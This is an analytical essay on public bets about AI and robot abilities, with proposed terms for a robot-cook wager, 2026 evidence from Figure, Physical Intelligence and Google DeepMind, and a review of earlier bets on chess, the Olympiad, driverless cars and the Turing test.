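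> The believer wins if, by 31 December 2029, one model of robot cooks an acceptable dish in each of 59 home kitchens, one after another. The bettors name a tester and a substitute now, neither of whom has money in the maker or the bet. The tester buys the robot on terms open to the public, for no more than $50,000 in December 2026 dollars, and draws the homes by lot from volunteers. The maker has no information about the homes beforehand, and the robot gets one hour to look around. On the day, the tester draws by lot a recipe that has at least three ingredients and involves both cutting and heating. The robot may take up to three times as long as the recipe states. The dish passes if two out of three tasters recognise it and would eat a full portion. Nobody may steer, advise or reset the robot until it has served the food. The tester logs the robot's connections and puts an observer wherever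 the maker's staff work. The test fails if there is a fire, a flood or an injury, or if the robot breaks more than three items in total. Each model gets one attempt a year, and the tester publishes every attempt. If nobody has completed a test by the deadline, the sceptic wins.

The number 59 comes from the same arithmetic as Brundage's twenty proofs. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has just under a 5% chance of 59 successes in a row, so a perfect run supports a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

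The test needs 59 different kitchens rather than 59 dishes in a few kitchens. A robot that can't work a particular kind of hob will fail on every dish in that house, so bettors learn little from the second and third dishes there. Success in three kitchens, the minimum on Metaculus, shows only that a robot can cope with more than about 37% of kitchens, however many dishes it makes in each. Holson warned in Scientific American that even a different table, different lighting and a different sock might make the robots that had won his medals fail. Epoch AI likewise advises against assuming that a robot can transfer its skills to new places unless someone has demonstrated that it can.

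Even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would fail the test 45% of the time. If the believer objects, the bettors can allow one failure in 93 kitchens, which supports the same 95% but would fail that robot only about 25% of the time.

Teleoperation needs its own clause because the makers already have the equipment for it. Holson explains that a person typically operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the company trains a model to imitate the recordings. Staff could use the same controls to help a robot in the middle of a test. The clause therefore requires an observer to watch the staff. A ban on all outside connections would be simpler to enforce, but it would also exclude robots that do their computing in a data centre.

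The time limit depends on what the bettors care about. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, and points out that a household robot could be five times slower and still be valuable if it works while its owner is out. That is truer of laundry than of dinner, which people want hot and on the same evening. At a fifth of human speed, a half-hour recipe takes two and a half hours. Three times as long as a person takes seems a fair limit for a robot cook, though a professional kitchen would need a limit closer to the 130% on Metaculus.

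Breakages need a separate allowance. Suppose the robot handles twenty items per meal and breaks one item in a thousand. Over 59 meals, it would have a 69% chance of breaking at least one, so it would probably fail a test that allowed no breakages, even though it is about as careful as many people. If the test allowed three, it would have a 97% chance of passing. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule about near misses is stricter, but it requires the tester to guess what might have broken.

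The tasters are there because readers complained that some robots in Holson's first round seemed to wave a sponge around without cleaning much. In the second round, he asked for a counter with no ketchup left on it. A bet on cooking should likewise judge the food and not the robot's movements.

Price is the term people are most likely to leave out of a bet. Traders on the household robot market argued about a price limit after they had already bet. One wanted a limit equal to the cost of hiring people for five years. Others replied that the terms had no limit and that it was too late to add one. Another thought that the requirement for satisfied users implied a robot that people could buy or lease. Whether a laboratory robot that cost $1 million to run would count might therefore depend on how the market's creator reads one sentence. The currency year matters too, since Barnett admitted that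 he had adjusted carelessly for inflation in his own bet.

Requiring the tester to buy the robot also makes it harder for the maker to prepare a special one. Companies choose what to film, and in his second round Holson stopped asking for normal-speed video because he couldn't get them to provide it. But this clause changes the bet from whether anyone can build a robot cook to whether anyone sells one, and the two could be many years apart. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Bettors who care only about ability should delete the price clause and let the maker lend a robot, though the maker may refuse, in which case the sceptic wins by default.

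Someone also has to pay for the test. If each visit cost $500, testing in 59 kitchens would cost $29,500, not counting the robot, which is more than Marcus and Brundage have at stake between them. Two people betting $500 each could settle for 14 kitchens, but a perfect run would then support a reliability of only 80%. The robot might still ruin one dinner in five, which is too many for a competent cook. The $500,000 that Marcus's supporters offered in 2022 would have covered the full test several times over.

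## What robots could do by late 2026, measured against the wagers

Nobody has yet tested a robot cook in 59 unfamiliar kitchens. The closest published test is from September 2026, by Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its robots put toys in a basket, fold towels and make beds there.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes rules stricter than those of most robot demonstrations. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the robots had not trained with the toys, towels or bedding. For each chore, the company used one fixed version of its control model, Helix 2.5, in every home. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore within the time limits and nobody had to step in for safety.

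Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* reports that Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. They succeeded 67% of the time with beds, 62% with towels and 40% with toys, rates consistent with 140 attempts at each chore. Figure also tested a second model that had the same chore training but no earlier training on Index, the company's large collection of data on human behaviour. That model succeeded 9% of the time.

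This is good evidence that a robot can take a skill into a home it has never seen. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the places where it would work. But the success rates are far too low to win a kitchen bet. Even the smallest version of the kitchen test requires a robot to succeed in 14 homes in a row, and one that succeeds 67% of the time would manage that about once in 270 tries.

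The robot's score for collecting toys was low partly because there were 13 to 15 of them, and missing one meant failure. If it had the same chance with each of 14 toys, a 40% chance of collecting them all implies about a 94% chance with each. To finish the job 99% of the time, it would need a 99.93% chance with each toy. Cooking dinner can easily take 14 steps too, and a mistake in a step that involves hot oil could cause injury.

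The time limits were generous. A robot had up to a minute per toy, while a person can pick one up in a few seconds. Figure had also trained the robots in these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them. A robot cook that had to follow a recipe chosen at random would face a new home, new objects and a new task at once.

Figure chose the chores, ran the test and announced the results itself. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, posted four hours of footage, far more than robot makers usually release. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the footage can't show them all unless Figure sped it up. A bettor would still want an observer with no stake in the company.

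### Unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence, the company that did 11 of Benjie Holson's first 15 tasks, has tested its robots on jobs they had not trained for. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can control several kinds of robot arm. Researchers tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. If each sequence ran once, the test had between 42 and 84 instructions.

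This test scored the robot on the share of instructions it followed, so it got partial credit, unlike Figure's robots. A robot that follows five of six instructions scores 83%, even though the missed step may spoil the result. Across all their experiments, the researchers report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot.

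π0.7 can do several of the familiar kitchen tasks. It can peel vegetables, slice a courgette, make a peanut butter sandwich and work an espresso machine. Working an espresso machine covers a good part of Steve Wozniak's coffee test, but the test also requires a robot to find everything in an unfamiliar house.

Long tasks that π0.7 had not trained on were much harder. Ai and colleagues write that just asking it to cook a sweet potato would not work. A person had to talk it through steps such as picking up the potato and opening the air fryer. The task was also smaller than it sounds, because the robot got full marks for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. In a companion task, the robot tipped eight fake chips onto a plate.

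A coach supplies the whole plan but never touches the controls, so a bet that banned only teleoperation would allow coaching. This is why the kitchen term above also bans advice. The researchers later trained a second model on the coach's instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the coach had. That may be an easy way to teach a robot a recipe, but the recipe is then no longer unfamiliar to the robot.

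It can be hard to tell whether a task is unfamiliar to a robot. The researchers admit that their training data is so large and varied that it may contain related skills under other labels. Two bettors would have the same problem and no access to the data, which is a good reason to draw the recipe on the day.

π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no laundry-folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Thirty attempts can't establish that the two are equal, since a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90% could easily produce that result. The paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts by the robot. Still, the experts' failures matter to anyone drafting a bet with a 1% error limit: on unfamiliar equipment,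 even a robot with a skilled person at the controls might not meet it.

Google DeepMind released its own robot model, Gemini Robotics 2, at the end of July. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the 11 success rates that the company published:

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Humanoid | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
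| Humanoid | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
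| Two arms with grippers | Assemble kits of tools | 78.9% |
| Two arms with grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The rates were reported without the number of attempts. All five rates for the five-fingered hand are multiples of 4%, so there may have been 25 attempts at each task. If so, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be from about 20% to 55%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a model that can do tasks it wasn't trained on, but the company didn't present any of these rates as a test of that claim or of performance in an unfamiliar home. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, concedes that the robots also need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, considers true dexterity a distant goal.

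Another Google DeepMind test helps separate planning from movement. The company's planning model directed either a robot's own control model or a person operating the robot remotely. According to Utomo, the planner scored 60% with the control model and 74% with the person. Better movement would therefore raise the score, but even with human control it was far below 99%.

### Ten hours of parcels

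Robots have improved most visibly on the speed condition. In May 2026 Figure held a ten-hour contest between its robots and one of its interns, Aimé Gérard. Each side picked up parcels, turned them barcode down, and put them on a conveyor belt. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* gives the final score as 12,924 parcels for Gérard and 12,732 for the robots. The robots worked one at a time, swapping places so that two could charge.

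The reported averages of 2.79 seconds per parcel for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots are the ten hours divided by the number of parcels each side handled, so his average includes the breaks that Californian law gave him. If he rested for a total of one hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per parcel while working, and the robots were about 13% slower. Either way, the robots' speed relative to his would be within the time limits for Barnett and Besiroglu's dishes and the robot cook on Metaculus. In an earlier hour-long demonstration, a Figure robot handled parcels about four times more slowly than an average worker, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI.

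But near-parity on parcels isn't evidence that the robots are general-purpose, since an ordinary dishwasher also keeps up with people at one repeated job. The robots repeated one short job 12,732 times at one belt, so the run measured their performance there very well but gave almost no information about other places or tasks. Mistakes also matter less on a conveyor belt, because a parcel that goes wrong doesn't spoil the next one, whereas a cook who burns the onions has to start again.

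The contest does provide evidence of endurance, which the tests in homes do not. The Hindustan Times points out that it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. Figure had also been streaming its robots' parcel work live for days. A long live stream is harder to stage than a short clip, although viewers can't see whether anybody off camera is helping. Spider's Web gives no error rate for either side, so a bettor who cared about accuracy would need more information than the score.

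### The apple and the moved table

At a conference in November 2026, Musk dismissed many humanoid robot demonstrations as staged, with movements programmed in advance. As an example, he said a robot that picks up an apple from a table would no longer be able to do it if someone moved the table.

On 23 November Adcock replied with a 41-second video. In it, a Figure robot picks up an apple and puts it back, a person moves the table, and the robot walks to the new position and picks up the apple again. Adcock said the robot was fully autonomous and had no special training for the scene.

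Musk was describing a real weakness. The Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls it the "blind gymnast" problem: a robot can perform a routine it has practised in simulation and then fall over an unexpected kerb. Barnett and Besiroglu required dishes to start in natural positions to guard against a similar problem.

If Adcock's description is accurate, the video refutes Musk's statement as it applies to Figure, because one success disproves a claim that something can't be done. But the video can't show how often the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds only one time in ten would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes, and the company could post that take. Viewers also have only Adcock's word that nobody was steering the robot.

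Figure's test in September was much better evidence, though it was a less direct answer to Musk. It included the failures, and making a bed in a stranger's home requires far more adaptation than finding an apple on a table that has moved across the room.

### Robots that people can buy

A bettor who wants an outside tester to buy the robot has few robots to choose from. The best-known home robot is 1X's Neo. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that early buyers pay $20,000, that a subscription will cost $499 a month, and that 1X planned to start American deliveries in 2026. Neo would easily meet the $50,000 price limit in the kitchen term. Figure doesn't sell its current humanoid to households, and Rivière and Denain price it at $130,000, which is over the limit.

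Neo comes with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a session with a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. There appear to be no public figures for how many Neos 1X has delivered or how much of their work people do by teleoperation. The teleoperation figure matters more for a bet. An owner who cares only about getting the dishes clean might not notice whether Neo does 95% of its chores alone or 5%.

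Remote help is legitimate and may make good business sense. According to the Hindustan Times, some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles, and a robot can learn from the jobs that a person steers it through. The newspaper also describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, that charges $60 an hour to clean customers' homes with a humanoid robot. A paying customer is evidence that the service is useful, but settling a bet on autonomy requires knowing whether the robot or a remote person is doing the work.

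Most humanoids don't do household work. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went into entertainment, research or data collection, according to the Hindustan Times.

### What Musk, Aschenbrenner and Brooks expect

Musk said in November that within one or two months Tesla might demonstrate its Optimus robot coping with this sort of surprise. He thought it might do more complex household chores in about 12 to 18 months, or roughly November 2027 to May 2028. Playtech describes these dates as Musk's personal estimates, not a Tesla schedule. If they are right, a robot cook could arrive before the deadline in Marcus's 2022 offer. Musk runs Tesla and is its largest shareholder, so he gains when investors believe in Optimus.

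Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a breakthrough in robotics perhaps in the second half of 2027. He runs an investment fund that trades on his views about AI, which gives him a reason to be right. But he can also profit if other investors adopt his view, even if it is wrong.

Rodney Brooks is much less impressed. In September 2026 Marcus quoted his judgment that the humanoids now deployed are far less than 1% as productive as humans. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He knows the business better than most people who forecast it, but he has a commercial interest in customers preferring wheeled robots to legged ones.

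Brooks was describing the present, so he could be right even if Musk and Aschenbrenner are right about 2027. His number is harder to reconcile with the parcel sorting by Figure's robots. Three of them sorted more than 30,000 parcels in their first 24 hours on the live stream. That is about 10,000 per robot, or 77% of Gérard's total for his ten hours. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's previous robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, though BMW had to put up extra barriers around it.

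An average over all deployed humanoids could still be very low, because many of them dance, collect data or stand in laboratories. But Counterpoint's figure alone doesn't show that the average is below 1%. If 60% of the robots did no useful work and the other 40% worked at 3% of a person's rate, the average would be 1.2%. Brooks may well be right, but his figure is best read as an expert's rough judgment until someone publishes a whole fleet's working hours and output.

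None of the three forecasts is specific enough to bet on as written. Bettors would have to define "breakthrough" and "more complex chores" and agree on how to measure productivity for Brooks's percentage.

### The dishes and the cook in December 2026

No robot has met the dishes wager. The closest anyone has come is a four-minute demonstration that Figure released on 27 January 2026. In *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, Ngo (2026) describes how a robot running Helix 02 emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets, reloaded the dishwasher and started it, taking 61 separate actions without human intervention.

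Rivière and Denain judge Figure's robot to be about 40% slower than a person. Depending on whether that refers to time or speed, it needed about 140% or 167% of a person's time, and Barnett and Besiroglu's limit was 120%. It handled glasses, bowls and plates but no small cutlery. Their terms also call for an error rate below 1%, and one clean run is no evidence of that. (They would not have held it against Figure that the robot had trained on data from the same kitchen, since they never required an unfamiliar one.)

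A robot could probably wash dishes well enough to meet the wager's terms. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* explains that the racks leave only centimetres to spare and that plates can be slippery or stacked together. It also says that the company taught an earlier model to load them with new data alone. A company trying to meet the terms could collect more data in a single kitchen and work on speed, as Figure evidently did with parcels. Barnett's feeling that he was right about the dishes is justified for the bet that ended on 1 January 2026, nearly four weeks before Figure's demonstration, but looks much less justified for the one that runs to 2030.

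**The cooking wager is unmet and untested.** In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals in the lowest of their five categories. Robots had made an omelette and a sandwich and cooked shrimp in a pan, but apart from specialised kitchen machines, none had made pasta or a salad. In demonstrations of one of the most capable systems, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. With π0.7, a robot has since done some of the peeling and slicing itself, but it still needed coaching to put a sweet potato in an air fryer.

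There seems to be no public test in which a robot cooked unfamiliar recipes in unfamiliar kitchens without help. A robot that finished each dish 80% of the time, the top of the range that Ai and colleagues report for new tasks, would have about a 1% chance of making all 20 dishes in the Metaculus question without a failure. The real chance would be lower, because the tasks in that study were mostly much simpler than cooking a meal.

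Marcus's condition that a single system must do three of the five tasks looks easier to meet than when he added it. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a camera. If models like Astra learn to cook, the same system could also do the task involving novels. So far, no system can do the cooking task, as Marcus predicted, and his deadline is three years away.

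## How earlier bets on machine abilities turned out

Over the past ten years, people who bet against AI at purely digital tasks have mostly lost, though Marcus is still right about robot cooks. In an earlier period, David Levy won both of his bets against chess programs.

Levy had also doubted that programs would soon be any good at Go. Few people worry about powerful AI more than Eliezer Yudkowsky does, but in 2016 he underestimated it and bet thousands of dollars that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not win its Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won by four games to one. In a comment under a blog post by Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky said that he had been on the same side as the superforecasters, people whom the Good Judgment Project picked for their excellent forecasting records.

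### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan had a perfect record in public bets when he turned to AI. ChatGPT had just got a D on the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise too much and deliver too little, and he saw no strong reason to make an exception for AI. Matthew Barnett took the other side of the bet in January 2023. Barnett had previously bet against fast progress, but two months earlier he had said that he would probably lose that bet.

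By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan will mark the answers on the same scale as his students'. If the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his $500 at the start. (The terms don't say whether he gets it back as well if he wins. Presumably he does, since otherwise winning would only return his own money.)

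Barnett's opponent marks the exams, which is unusual for a bet, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four exams, the bet is off. Using the most recent exams was a good choice because AI companies have had less chance to train on them than on the five image prompts in Scott Alexander's bet.

Caplan's readers doubted the bet for different reasons. One joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need at work, much as Caplan argues about human students. Another pointed out that someone who dismisses new technologies based on a 95% failure rate will be right about most of them but wrong about every one that transforms the world.

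GPT-4 came out about two months after the bet began. A reader gave it the same midterm, and it scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. It got full marks for explaining what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics that required applying supply and demand. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

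Caplan first suspected that the exam was in GPT-4's training data, because he had published it on his blog. Friends assured him that it wasn't, and he then tried an exam that the model could not have seen. GPT-4 got another A, and Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Barnett, who was on the winning side of the bet, had marked the model's answers to the first exam himself and was more cautious. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the model hadn't got its A by a huge margin, and that he wasn't sure the result was good enough to win the bet.

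Caplan did not concede, but he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and remarked that inflation was reducing the real value of his repayment. If the AI's chance of an A is the same and independent for each exam, his estimate implies that this chance is about 90%. Manifold's traders at one point gave him a 7% chance of winning. He had changed his mind within three months of making the bet, but there is no sign that he has paid, so it counts as open.

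### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They looked for a nearer-term question they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

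Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on their bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano instead offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if one did. One bit is a factor of two, which matches their forecasts: Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. After a win, a reader who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor, and he would gain only about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule to a footnote.

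He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which few bettors do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. If the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would raise both by less. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving that problem.

In July 2025, at the last International Mathematical Olympiad that counted for the bet, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano therefore lost, although the outcome he had called least likely, an AI solving the hardest problem, still hadn't happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result provided little evidence about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already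 solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had worded one of the terms differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to use his own version, which was more precise. The difference did not affect the outcome. According to a commenter, Christiano confirmed the result, and the market paid out to those who had bet on gold.

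Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too had thought an AI gold medal unlikely, just less so than Christiano did. Several bystanders were closer than either bettor. A problem-setter for another olympiad had warned in the comments that dedicated programs could already solve most geometry problems, and that in an easy year they might win gold without solving the hardest question. Another commenter gave 30%, and one trader said he had found the Manifold price at 58% and bet it down to 40%.

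### Driverless cars

None of these bets required a machine to move anything. Driving is the closest physical comparison with a general-purpose robot, since a car also has to see what is around it, guess what people will do next and act safely. Bettors usually define success by a scale that the engineering body SAE published in 2014, which Freethink's *Oculus exec bets $10,000 we'll have fully autonomous cars by 2030* explains:

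- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car
- **Level 1:** the car helps with either steering or speed
- **Level 2:** the car handles both, but a person must watch the road all the time
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when it asks
- **Level 4:** the car never needs a person to take over, but it works only in certain areas or conditions
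- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions that a person could manage

The programmer John Carmack, who helped create the game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, that fully autonomous (Level 5) cars would be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. The loser will give $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood, in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, said everyone was underestimating how hard full autonomy is, though he would celebrate if he lost. Carmack had suggested the bet partly to publicize science and engineering.

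Atwood defined two of the terms. Level 5 means that the car does all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and the passenger only picks a destination. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States. The two terms are hard to reconcile. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, already carries passengers in Phoenix, one of the ten, with nobody at the wheel. To a passenger, this looks a lot like what Atwood described, but it is still Level 4 because the cars stay inside areas that Waymo has chosen.

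If a judge applies the SAE definition, Atwood will probably win, even if robotaxis cover all ten cities by 2030. Carmack could argue that the bettors must have meant city driving, since a car that works everywhere wouldn't need a clause about cities. The announcement doesn't name a judge. The same distinction would matter for cooking robots. A robot that cooks well in houses its maker has prepared is at something like Level 4, whereas Marcus's "arbitrary kitchen" would require Level 5.

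Barnett and Besiroglu's Tesla milestone was also close to Level 5. It required cars that could travel between arbitrary legal locations in the United States. The error rates had to cover all the weather people normally drive in and include any mistake that a human had stepped in to prevent. In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents". A car that made one major mistake every 100,000 miles would have only about a 2% chance of driving that far without one, so the figure appears to beat their threshold. But Tesla chose the roads and decided what was notable. It might not have counted a car getting stuck on the way to its destination, which is a major mistake under Barnett and Besiroglu's terms.

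Two journalists, Tim Lee and Ryan Avent, bet on whether self-driving cars would become widely available to people without a driving licence. According to National Review, Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s, because a product that can kill people takes a long time to bring to market. He also pointed to liability, since a driver who injures someone usually pays no more than the insurance covers, while a large car company would have far more to lose. People without licences can now ride in robotaxis in at least some cities, but they can't yet buy a self-driving car to use on their own, so the outcome of the bet depends on what "available" means.

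### Waymo against Tesla

Gary Marcus has one accepted bet about machines that act in the physical world, made with the forecaster Nathan Young about the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. The stake and the exact measure of progress don't appear to be public. Marcus has criticised Tesla's cars for years, so he is presumably backing Waymo. Forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) closes on 31 December 2026. At one point eight forecasters gave Marcus a 66% chance of winning and Young 27%, with the rest on some other outcome.

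The missing measure matters because each company leads on some measure. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the Texas register on 10 November, against Waymo's 1,297. In late May Tesla had only 42. But registering a vehicle only gives a company permission to run it. The register doesn't show how many cars are carrying passengers, and it leaves out the other states where Waymo operates.

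Waymo is far ahead on distance. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that by September 2026 Tesla had driven one million miles without supervision, while Waymo had passed 200 million without a driver. Tesla did not say how many of its miles were paid trips and how many were tests. It had added 620,000 of them in about six weeks, or roughly 103,000 a week, though TechRadar gives a figure of 148,000 a week, which would fit a period of about a month. Waymo drove its second 100 million miles between the start of 2025 and September 2026, so it must have averaged at least 1.1 million a week.

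If the bet is about rides, Young needs something extraordinary to happen in the last weeks of the year. Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* stood at 13% at one point, and that market counts unsupervised trips in any Tesla, including privately owned ones. If the bet is about fleet size in Texas or rate of growth, Young could win it. Either way, the result will be better evidence about the two companies than about what cars can do, because both could improve enormously or stall without changing which of them is ahead.

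### The Turing test in 2029

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet has three years left. Both men have a strong reason to care about the result, because if Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to his own foundation.

The test in Kurzweil's rules is much harder than a short chat. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. A full session includes at least three such trials.

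In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped his side of the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he tried the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected many dubious claims before a real pass.

Fluency is no longer much of an obstacle to passing the Turing test. Today's models can hold a long conversation on almost any subject, and a judge might catch one because its answers are too knowledgeable or too good. Companies also train their assistants to say that they are AI, so someone would have to prepare a model to pass for a person. In his 2002 bet with Ray Kurzweil, Mitch Kapor argued that a clever judge would detect a machine that had no body or human experience. That argument looks weaker now that language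 models have learned to write about bodily experience from people's descriptions of it, but two hours with a determined expert would be a serious test of his argument.

Kurzweil can't win until somebody organises the required interviews. That may be why traders on Manifold at one point gave him only a 60% chance, since their market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner. Forecasters have given him 85% on the Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) wrote about the bet, though the two figures may come from different dates. On a related question, 175 forecasters gave a median date of May 2029 for an AI passing a long Turing test with expert, hostile judges, about seven months before Kurzweil's deadline.

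### Do doubters lose more often on software?

The table lists the main bets in this section together with those from earlier ones. The doubter is whoever thought success less likely.

| Bet | Doubter | Kind of task | Stakes or probabilities | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and four opponents: chess | Levy | Digital | £1,250, even odds | August 1978 | Doubter won |
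| Levy and McCracken: chess | Levy | Digital | $1,000 | 1984 | Doubter won |
| Yudkowsky: AlphaGo | Yudkowsky | Digital | Thousands of dollars | March 2016 | Doubter lost |
| Alexander and Vitor: images | Vitor | Digital | $100 | June 2025 | Doubter lost |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky: Olympiad | Christiano | Digital | 8% against 16%, no money | 2025 | Doubter lost |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: seven milestones | Barnett and Besiroglu | Five digital, two physical | $500 against $500; $500 against $1,500 | January 2026; January 2030 | Doubters conceded in 2023 |
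| Marcus and Young: robotaxis | Neither | Physical | Not public | End of 2026 | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage: ten tasks | Marcus | Digital | $2,000 against $20,000 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett: exams | Caplan | Digital | $500 each | January 2029 | Open; doubter expects to lose |
| Kapor and Kurzweil: Turing test | Kapor | Digital | $10,000 each | End of 2029 | Open |
| Atwood and Carmack: Level 5 cars | Atwood | Physical | $10,000 | January 2030 | Open |

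Doubters have lost four of the six settled bets, including all four since 2016. But none of the settled bets was on a purely physical task, so the table can't show that doubters do worse on software. Two more results wouldn't change that much. If doubters won the next two physical bets, there would still be about a one in five chance of both falling among the doubters' four wins even if the kind of task made no difference. Leaving out Levy's wins lowers that chance to one in fifteen, but it means choosing the sample after seeing the results.

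Six is also a generous count, because the bets overlap. An Olympiad gold medal was one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones, and they used Christiano's criteria for it, so two of the six bets were partly about the same event. (Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded before it happened.)

Their list allows a somewhat fairer comparison because the same two people chose all seven items at the same time. AI has since met the mathematics milestones, while no robot has met the dishes milestone and Tesla has yet to show that its cars meet the driving one. This fits the idea that physical tasks are harder, but the physical items also required the most reliability. The digital benchmarks required scores of 80% or 90%, while the robot had to avoid errors in more than 99% of its tests and the car had to go 100,000 miles between major mistakes.

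How often a machine had to succeed may explain more of the record than the difference between software and hardware does. Doubters lost to Alexander and Yudkowsky because an AI had to succeed only once or a few times. Alexander needed one correct picture out of ten for each of three prompts, and Yudkowsky needed a single good contest result in four years. AI still can't be trusted to write bug-free code, even though that is a software task. A bettor who expects doubters to do better on robots should therefore ask how often the robot has to succeed, since a doubter could easily lose a bet about one good cup of coffee.

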